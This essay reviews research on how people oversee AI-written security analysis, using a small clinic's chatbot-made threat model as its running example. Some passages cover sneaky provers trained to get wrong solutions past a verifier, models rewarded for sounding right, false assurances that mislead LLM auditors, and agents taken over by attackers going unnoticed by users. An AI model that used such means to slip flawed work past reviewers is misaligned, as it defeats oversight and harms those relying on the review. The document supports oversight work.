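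The explanations saved people some reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Reading less did not make people's judgements worse, though it might have if the explanations had misreported the documents.

Reviewers who read the evidence can still misjudge its reliability. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' publishers, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics. A reviewer might likewise trust a threat model because it gives "a 34% chance of attack", regardless of where that figure came from.

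### Surer, but hardly more accurate

In a smaller study, people became much more confident but only slightly more accurate after seeing a model's explanation of its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

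That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no significance test for the increase, and it could easily be due to chance. Accuracy stayed the same on one of the seven kinds of follow-up question and fell slightly on another, though Hong and Roth call the improvement consistent in their abstract. Some explanations misled people. One volunteer dropped a correct prediction because the explanation had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, a comparison that didn't determine how GPT-4 would answer the next question.

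The volunteers predicted what a model would say, not whether it was right, so the accuracy figures don't apply directly to review. The confidence figures are more relevant, although people may also feel surer because they are returning to a task. Theta's explanations had a similar but smaller effect, raising people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 when the answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because all of their participants had documents to base their confidence on. If so, explanations are most likely to create false confidence in reviewers who have no other information.

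### Arguments for and against

A chatbot that explains why an entry is right gives the reviewer the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people judge better when they also get the case against. The participants were high school graduates, and the mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw a model's answers to eight problems, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

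Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working-out that the model DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers, and the third saw a short summary of it. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, which another model had written afterwards. The fifth read arguments on both sides. The last column of the table gives *false trust*, Palod and colleagues' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

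| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The paper's table doesn't support its abstract, which claims that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right from wrong. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they told right from wrong as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong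 answers by only 4. The group that saw the answer alone had the highest false trust of all, although the paper states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust over the answer alone.

The significance tests are little help because they compare each of the other groups only with the group that saw both sides. No test compares the trace or the one-sided argument with the answer alone, which is the comparison required to support the abstract's main claim. People who saw both sides did judge significantly more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who read a one-sided argument (p = 0.017). They also accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, 47% compared with 54%, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.156).

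Even the gain in correct judgements, about 7 points, is uncertain, with a simple 95% confidence interval from −3 to 17. Arguing both sides is a promising alternative to arguing one, but this evidence is not enough to conclude that it beats showing the working.

The helpfulness ratings are a better reason for worry. People found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, the arguments on both sides 72% and the trace 57%. A company that chose the format its users found most helpful would therefore choose the one with which they accepted the most wrong answers. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The traces people found unhelpful came mostly with wrong answers, so the low ratings were partly justified.

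The case against an answer can also be too vague to help. In one example the answer was right, and the model's objections were that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule or made a mistake integrating by parts, which would fit almost any problem of that type. An objection to the clinic's SQL injection entry could be just as vague ("the severity may be overstated") or more specific ("this is wrong if the queries are parameterised"). With the specific objection, the developers know what to look up. Participants in the experiment were not supposed to look anything up, so the results probably understate how useful a specific objection could be.

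### Hedges and confidence scores

A model can also state how sure it is. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than the others, so the stated certainty could not help people tell which verdicts were right.

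The same habit would have made them better judges if the number had tracked whether the answers were correct. A confidence score therefore helps a reviewer only as much as it separates right answers from wrong ones, and she usually can't tell from the answer itself whether it does.

Explaining the uncertainty in words didn't solve this. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified the claim as false with 31% certainty. One document quoted the claim's wording to deny it, but the explanation listed the matching words as a reason for doubt. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

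Hedged wording has worked better than confidence scores. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people lowered their estimates when they read "I am not sure", so matching a model's wording to its internal confidence looked promising. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance. Palod and colleagues summarise an experiment with an older kind of AI system, in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Among answers with the same score, people still couldn't tell which were wrong.

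A confidence score might be more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what to believe. Suppose a model at a security operations centre dismisses 900 alerts in a day, and 6 of them are real attacks. It marks 100 of the dismissals as doubtful, including 3 of the 6 attacks. An analyst who reads only the doubtful ones finds half of the missed attacks by doing a ninth of the work. The other 3 attacks are now harder to find, because they are among the 800 alerts that the model marked as safe and nobody plans to open.

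Whether this works depends on how often the attacks are among the alerts the model doubts. If the model's doubts were unrelated to its errors, the 100 doubtful alerts would include an attack on only about half of all days. None of these experiments used security alerts, so for a SOC this remains a proposal. The experiments with people used trivia, exam questions and news claims, where a wrong answer had little or no consequence for the participant. A SOC could test the idea with little effort by having analysts also read a random sample of the confident dismissals.

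### Training a model to be easy to check

The changes so far alter what a reader sees. A developer can also train the model itself to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, proposed an early method for this, which works like a contest between models:

1. The developer trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
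2. The developer trains "helpful" provers, which earn a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers, which earn one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The developer trains the verifier again, so that it learns to resist the sneaky provers' tricks, and repeats the cycle.

The verifier is deliberately small because a large one might follow an argument that no hurried person could. A prover trained to convince a small verifier should therefore learn to explain its reasoning plainly. Over the training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool.

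Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately and the sneaky provers' less accurately. A developer would naturally release a helpful prover, but even a helpful prover makes mistakes, and the method protects a reader only if those mistakes don't look like a sneaky prover's.

Wen and colleagues' experiment, later in 2024, shows how a developer who rewards a model for sounding right might accidentally train something like a sneaky prover. The main advantage of Kirchner's method over training on approval alone is that it also rewards correctness.

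The main obstacle to using the method for threat models is that the developer needs a large supply of problems with known answers. Some entries could qualify, because a program can determine whether a site's queries are parameterised, but there is no answer key for whether an employee of the message provider would misuse a reset code. The verifier also judges only the solution it is given, so a threat list could consist entirely of short, clear, correct entries and still leave out the reset codes, unless the developer also rewarded the prover for completeness.

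### A second model as critic

If the clinic's developers can't find the mistakes themselves, they might ask another model to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to criticize code written by a language model. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

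The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to "fix" code that was already right. They may have caught more real bugs only because they flagged more problems overall. The most important result is therefore that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The teams were better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones because the contractors could read the code and reject bad criticisms. The clinic's developers could do the same for SQL injection, but they would struggle to judge a criticism of the message provider's internal controls.

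A critic may also miss the same things as the model it is checking. Suppose the clinic's first list contains 30 of the 50 real threats, and the developers can choose between two critics, each of which would find 30 of the 50 on its own:

| | Finds among the 30 listed threats | Finds among the 20 missing threats | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with unrelated blind spots | 18 | 12 | 8 |
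| Critic with similar blind spots | 26 | 4 | 16 |

The two critics would get the same recall on a test, but one adds twelve new threats and the other adds only four. Developers who see only four additions may conclude that the first list was nearly complete. Adamov and colleagues found that a GPT-5 tool and Microsoft's older tool each covered flaws the other missed, so a critic that works differently may be more useful than one with a higher score.

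Choosing a critic from another company may not be enough. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models from four vendors as auditors of C and C++ code and found that they tended to share a weakness. Each model judged whether a function was vulnerable, given its code and notes from a static analysis tool. The functions came in pairs, one with a vulnerability and one in which a programmer had fixed it. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either by adding a false assurance that the vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, or by adding a false alarm that the fixed function lacked the check the programmer had added.

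True notes improved the models' accuracy by only about 2 points. False assurances lowered their detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. The likely reason is that an alarm about a missing check leads the model to look for the check and find it, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. The pattern held on average across seven new models, although its size varied.

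The same imbalance affects people who read threat lists. A developer who doubts an alarm such as "SQL injection, severity: high" knows where to look. An assurance such as "Password resets: protected by a one-time code" is true but incomplete, and it discourages the reader from looking further into password resets, where the clinic has its worst problem. Liu and Gao tested no human reviewers, but their advice to check a tool's guarantees before relying on them seems just as sound for people.

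Telling the models to be careful did not reliably improve their accuracy. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new data. A checklist lowered one model's accuracy in a preliminary test on 30 pairs. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without help but only 5 or 6 with the checklist, because working through it made the model more likely to call a function safe.

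Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. A model checked each note against the code in one request, and the auditor saw which notes had failed in the next. This raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained only half as much, and its gain was not significant. The clinic's developers could do the same by starting a new conversation with one assurance and the relevant code, leaving out the rest of the threat model, and asking whether the code supports the assurance.

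### Rewriting one entry

The entry "SQL injection, severity: high" gives the developers nothing to check except the whole site. The experiments suggest what to add. Evidence should be on the page or one click away, the case against should be specific, and anything the entry takes for granted should be in plain view. The chatbot could then write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stranger can type database commands into the login form and read every patient's appointments. |
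| Assumption | The server puts whatever the visitor types directly into its database commands. |
| Evidence | None. The description of the site doesn't cover how the server builds its queries. |
| What would refute it | Every query that uses text from the form is parameterised. |

A developer can now open the code that handles the login form, see that its queries are parameterised and cross out the entry. She doesn't need to know how SQL injection works. She also has less to search, so if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about why people skip checking, she should be more willing to do it. The revised answer omits the severity rating because there is no point in rating an attack before anyone knows whether it is possible.

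None of these experiments tested this format, and a model could fill it in badly, for example by citing "login.py, line 40" as evidence without having seen the file. That would still be better than "high", because the developer would see that the evidence was made up as soon as she looked for line 40.

The assumption line might even help with the reset codes. If the list has an entry about strangers who guess passwords, its remedy may be to let patients reset a password by text message. The assumption would be that only the patient can read the text. If the model writes that down, a developer can check the clinic's account with the message provider and see that it's false. But the model may leave out the assumption for the same reason it left out the threat.

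## What does effective human oversight of machine-written security analysis require?

An entry that states its assumption and its evidence is easier to check, but a developer still has to open the code, and her employer has to let her act on what she finds. Lawmakers and researchers call this kind of checking *human oversight*. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do that reliably only if she meets four conditions. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the clinic.

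| Condition | Meaning | What the clinic's reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Authority to strike out entries, add new ones and delay a release |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Skill in threat modelling, the code, and access to the people who designed the site |
| Self-control | She can choose what to do, keep her attention on it and carry it out | Enough time, in sessions short enough for her to stay alert |
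| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A job in which finding a serious problem doesn't count against her |

Oversight is effective only if the reviewer has the power to change what happens. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. A developer at the clinic has much the same problem if she can rate the reset codes "high" in a document but the owner will launch the site on Monday regardless.

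Nobody at the clinic has all the knowledge a reviewer needs, so several people may have to share the work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of division. One person might check single outputs, an expert might take the borderline cases, and developers might watch for patterns over time. They add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to it and trains them. Two developers glancing through a list they happened to ask for would not meet that standard.

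Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to cover working conditions as well as the overseer's character. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, they count the oversight as ineffective, even if the watcher is conscientious. By that standard, an employer who gives a reviewer an hour to check 50 pages makes effective oversight impossible.

Intentions can go wrong without anyone being malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to pick the best candidates may conflict with the duty to check the software for unfairness. The clinic's developers have a similar conflict, because every real threat they add to the list means more work for them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely but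 can't guarantee them.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a developer who lacked the time, knowledge or authority to catch the reset codes isn't to blame for missing them. Their definition deliberately doesn't say how much skill or time is enough, because the answer varies with the job. An employer who wants to know whether a particular reviewer is good enough will have to measure the reviewer's performance.

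### Can a rule requiring review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People who can override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

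His other objection is that the rules make flawed systems look safe. An agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green reports that the chief himself admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The clinic's owner could similarly assure patients that "our developers have reviewed the security analysis", which would be true but might give patients little reason to think the analysis is right.

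Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because in some studies people did catch a system's errors. Green himself cites a case in which staff using a family screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues think oversight should not be dismissed until someone has made clear what effective oversight would be. Gaube and colleagues concede more to Green, accepting that some oversight may be impossible for people to do, and that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

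Green's best argument is that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. This objection applies strongly to omissions from a threat model, since noticing a missing threat takes about as much skill as listing it. It applies only weakly to bogus threats, because the developers can check those against code that the chatbot never saw.

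Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would also have to publish the results for public approval and keep monitoring afterwards. Most of this would be far too much for a clinic with two developers. A company that gives a threat-modelling tool to 500 developers could easily afford the experiments, and without them it has no basis for saying that a human checks the output.

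### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). In the version of the Act that Sterz and colleagues analyse, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

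Sterz and colleagues find this mention of automation bias out of place in a list of mostly technical measures, since exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases matter too. It is also a weak protection if Green is right that people who know about automation bias still suffer from it. Article 26 is more useful for reviewers because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That covers three of the four conditions fairly well, but the Act barely addresses the fourth, intentions.

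An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though the rules differ somewhat for public authorities.

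A chatbot that writes threat models almost certainly isn't high-risk in this sense. The nearest category on the list covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but Recital 55 of the Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's draft guidelines, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, exclude AI that monitors a grid's computer network for attacks but include AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down the grid. Because the guidelines are a draft, this boundary could still change. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk when a company uses it to write a threat model of a high-risk system, such as its hiring software.

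The AI Act does require organisations that use AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", whether or not the system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept this duty with small changes. The duty would apply to the clinic if the clinic were in the EU. A short lesson on bogus threats and omissions would be a sensible way to meet it, but the duty doesn't require anyone to check a threat list.

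The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) comes closer to threat modelling. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to assess each product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and take it into account in the design. A threat model is an obvious way to do much of this. The manufacturer is still responsible for the assessment if a chatbot writes it. The law probably doesn't cover the clinic, because it runs a website for its own patients and doesn't sell it, but it would cover a company that sold booking software for clinics to install.

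An AI-written threat model can therefore form part of a legally required risk assessment. Neither law specifies how a person should review it.

### Listing threats before reading the model's list

If the clinic's developers set aside time to review their chatbot's 40 entries properly, they should first look for threats themselves, using only the drawing. They follow each arrow and ask who could read, change or block the data, both on the way and after it arrives. They open the chatbot's list only after writing down every threat they think of.

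The best-known evidence for deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion comes from an experiment about food. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, in some cases along with its stated confidence. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think first, in which they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

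| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Designed to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Gave the best complete answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When a suggestion was wrong, the thinking designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing it immediately. They didn't improve overall results, presumably because people also ignored some good suggestions. The figures combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works by itself or that it works better than a 30-second wait. Even Green considers the approach promising, but he wants more research on it.

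An experiment with photographs of dinner is weak support for a rule about threat models. The stronger reason for developers to list threats before reading the chatbot's analysis is that they might otherwise miss the threats it omits, which the experiment didn't test. Once they have read 40 entries about login forms and floods of traffic, they will find it hard to think of other threats. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect in court, where a computer's risk score can make a judge selectively notice facts that agree with it. The developers' own list may be short and amateurish, but the chatbot won't have influenced it.

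### Small parts, shared assumptions and written reasons

Next, the developers divide the system into parts such as logins, appointments and messages, and ask the chatbot about one part at a time. Shostack reports on the Shostack + Friends Blog that in his own experiments with language models, "the bigger the task, the less reliable the results". Smaller requests also help the reviewer, who would struggle to stay alert for the four hours it takes to review 40 entries.

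Some evidence suggests that ease of checking matters more than warnings. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents on simulated tasks such as choosing a job candidate or managing email, without telling them that an attacker had tampered with the agent. Some saw only a fixed disclaimer, and others got an alert that interrupted their work. On two tasks that were easy to check, the alert raised the share of people who sensed something wrong from 6% to 40% (a cover letter) and from 10% to 50% (a web search). On two that take more work to check, the share rose only from 8% to 15% (trip planning) and from 9% to 15% (email). The percentages are rough because only 60 people, spread over nine tasks, got the alert, but they fit what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes.

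One participant in Li and colleagues' study described checking the first few results and then trusting the rest. Developers can shuffle the results so that the same ones don't always get the least attention.

Dividing the system can hide threats that arise only where the parts meet, such as the misuse of reset codes. The developers should therefore finish by going over the whole drawing.

They also need to check the assumptions behind each entry with whoever built that part of the system. In a large company, the reviewer would take a list of assumptions to the designers. At the clinic, each developer can check the parts the other wrote, and should ask to see evidence instead of accepting "yes, we handle that". For the text messages, the evidence is the clinic's account with the message provider, where the developers find they can read last week's reset codes. They still don't know which of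 the provider's employees can read them too, so they write to the provider and ask.

Finally, they record a reason for every decision:

| Threat | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection on the login form | Strike out | Every query that uses text from the form is parameterised |
| A flood of requests takes the site down | Keep, lower from critical to medium | The receptionist confirms that patients can book by phone |
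| An attacker copies records from the backup server | Strike out | The clinic has no backup server |
| Someone at the provider reads a reset code and logs in as a patient | Add, high | Codes are readable in the provider account |
| An intruder cancels appointments in bulk | Undecided | Nobody has checked whether the site limits cancellations |

The developers should give reasons for the entries they keep as well as those they strike out. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can backfire if people have to file a report only when they override a system, because they may leave its mistakes alone to avoid the report. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to supply a correction rejected fewer claims. The record should also allow "undecided", because a reviewer who has to choose between yes and no will sometimes guess.

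The reasons reviewers give are useful beyond a single review. If a company's reviewers strike out SQL injection from every threat model because the queries are parameterised, someone should give the AI that code before asking for the next one. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It fixes the source of the error so that people don't have to catch it every time.

Each step has some support, but none of these studies tested the whole procedure on threat models.

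### Can people learn from simulated failures?

Li and colleagues also propose using their simulated attacks for training, as a "security flight simulator" in which people can be deceived without harm. Among participants who had seen either the interrupting alert or a persistent reminder and who noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future.

That figure is weak evidence of whether the training works. It comes from people's own predictions right after the exercise, and the researchers didn't test later whether anyone had become better at spotting attacks. It also leaves out most of the people who needed the lesson. Participants who missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more, and some took the security alerts as a sign that the system was safe. A simulator would have to show people what they missed, because otherwise it could make them worse at spotting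 attacks.

Training reviewers on a system's errors is sound enough to try. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier process-control research in which experiencing a system's errors during training helped people identify such errors later. But Green warns that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. For threat models, the training should also cover mistakes that no attacker caused, because Li and colleagues studied agents that an attacker had taken over, whereas the clinic's chatbot made its mistakes without being compromised.

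### Measuring a review with planted errors

An employer can measure how well a reviewer catches bogus threats by planting some. Suppose one of the clinic's developers writes 10 plausible threats that don't apply to the site and mixes them into the list, and the other developer reviews it and flags 6 of them. Her detection rate is 60%, but 10 is a small number, and she might have been lucky or unlucky. A common way to allow for that is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted threats and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

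$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, the interval for the share of bogus threats she catches runs from about 31% to 83%. If she reviews four such lists and flags 24 of 40, it narrows to between 45% and 74%, which is still wide but rules out her catching nearly everything.

The employer also has to count the real threats that the reviewer strikes out. If she strikes out 3 of the 30, she accepts 90% of the real threats and 40% of the planted ones, so her discrimination is 50 percentage points.

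The planted threats should resemble the model's own mistakes. An entry about a backup server would be too easy to spot, because both developers know the clinic doesn't have one. Planting also raises the proportion of bogus entries, in this case from 10 out of 40 to 20 out of 50, so the reviewer may catch a larger share than usual. Whoever plants the threats has to remove them afterwards, or someone may waste time defending against one.

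To test whether the reviewer notices omissions, the first developer can delete five real threats from the chatbot's list before handing it over, then count how many the reviewer puts back. This is probably easier than spotting omissions in a real review, because the chatbot found all five of these threats, and the ones that matter most are those it missed.

### Estimating what everyone missed

The developers' own list can also be used to estimate roughly how many threats nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same arithmetic works for the overlap between two lists of threats, as long as neither list influenced the other.

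Suppose the developers try this on the part of the site that handles patients' accounts. They list 12 valid threats, the chatbot lists 20, and 8 are on both lists. The chatbot found 8 of the developers' 12, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the threats that exist, then its 20 are two thirds of the total:

$$N = \frac{12 \times 20}{8} = 30$$

Together the lists contain 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 different threats, so about 6 are missing from both.

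The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of matches. Two people may disagree about whether "stolen password" and "attacker logs in as a patient" are the same threat. If they count 10 matches instead of 8, the estimated number of missing threats falls to 2, and if they count 6, it rises to 14.

A more serious problem is that people and chatbots tend to find the same obvious threats. Suppose that this part of the site actually has 50 threats, 20 of them obvious and 30 obscure:

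| | Exist | Developers find | Chatbot finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious threats | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Obscure threats | 30 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 50 | 12 | 20 | about 8 |

The developers would see the same three numbers, 12, 20 and 8, and would again estimate that 6 threats are missing, when in fact 26 are. Overlapping blind spots nearly always lower the estimate, so it is best to treat it as a minimum, and even an estimate of zero would be a poor reason to stop looking.

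The method also fails if the developers read the chatbot's list first. They would repeat many of its entries, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. The list would then look more complete when the developers had given it less thought.

### When review isn't worth its cost

Suppose a bogus entry wastes four hours of somebody's time and a reviewer catches 60% of them. Each check takes 6 minutes and saves an average of 144 minutes if the entry is bogus. Checking pays only if more than 6 in 144 entries are bogus, or about 4%. At 25%, the clinic's list is far above that. On a list with 1% bogus entries, the developers would do better to skip this kind of checking and spend the time looking for omissions. (The sum leaves out any real threats that the reviewer strikes out by mistake, which would raise the threshold.)

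Checking also makes little sense when the remedy takes less work than the check. If the chatbot suggests limiting login attempts and the site's software has a setting for that, a developer can turn it on faster than she can work out whether anyone would try to guess passwords at a small clinic. She should still be careful with remedies that involve new code, since an unnecessary fix can introduce a bug.

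For some threats, an automated test works better than a reviewer. The developers can read every query today and find them all parameterised, but a developer may write an unsafe one next month. A program can scan the code for unsafe queries after every change, which a reviewer might tire of doing. The developers need to decide what counts as unsafe only once, when they set up the program.

When no test can settle a question, as with the reset codes, developers may be able to change the design so that the answer no longer matters. If the site requires a second proof of identity before it accepts a code, someone who reads the text can't log in with it alone, and the developers no longer need to judge whether strangers are honest. Green similarly argues that if officials don't trust a government algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Likewise, when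 most of a chatbot's entries turn out to be bogus, the developers should discard the list and supply better information before asking again, instead of repairing it line by line.

Sometimes nobody has the skill or the time for a real review. An unreviewed threat model may still leave the clinic better off than none, as Shostack concedes. The developers can fix the problems they can confirm and pay a specialist for a day to look at the parts that handle patients' data. They can write "not reviewed" at the top of the rest, so that the owner can't tell patients somebody has checked it.
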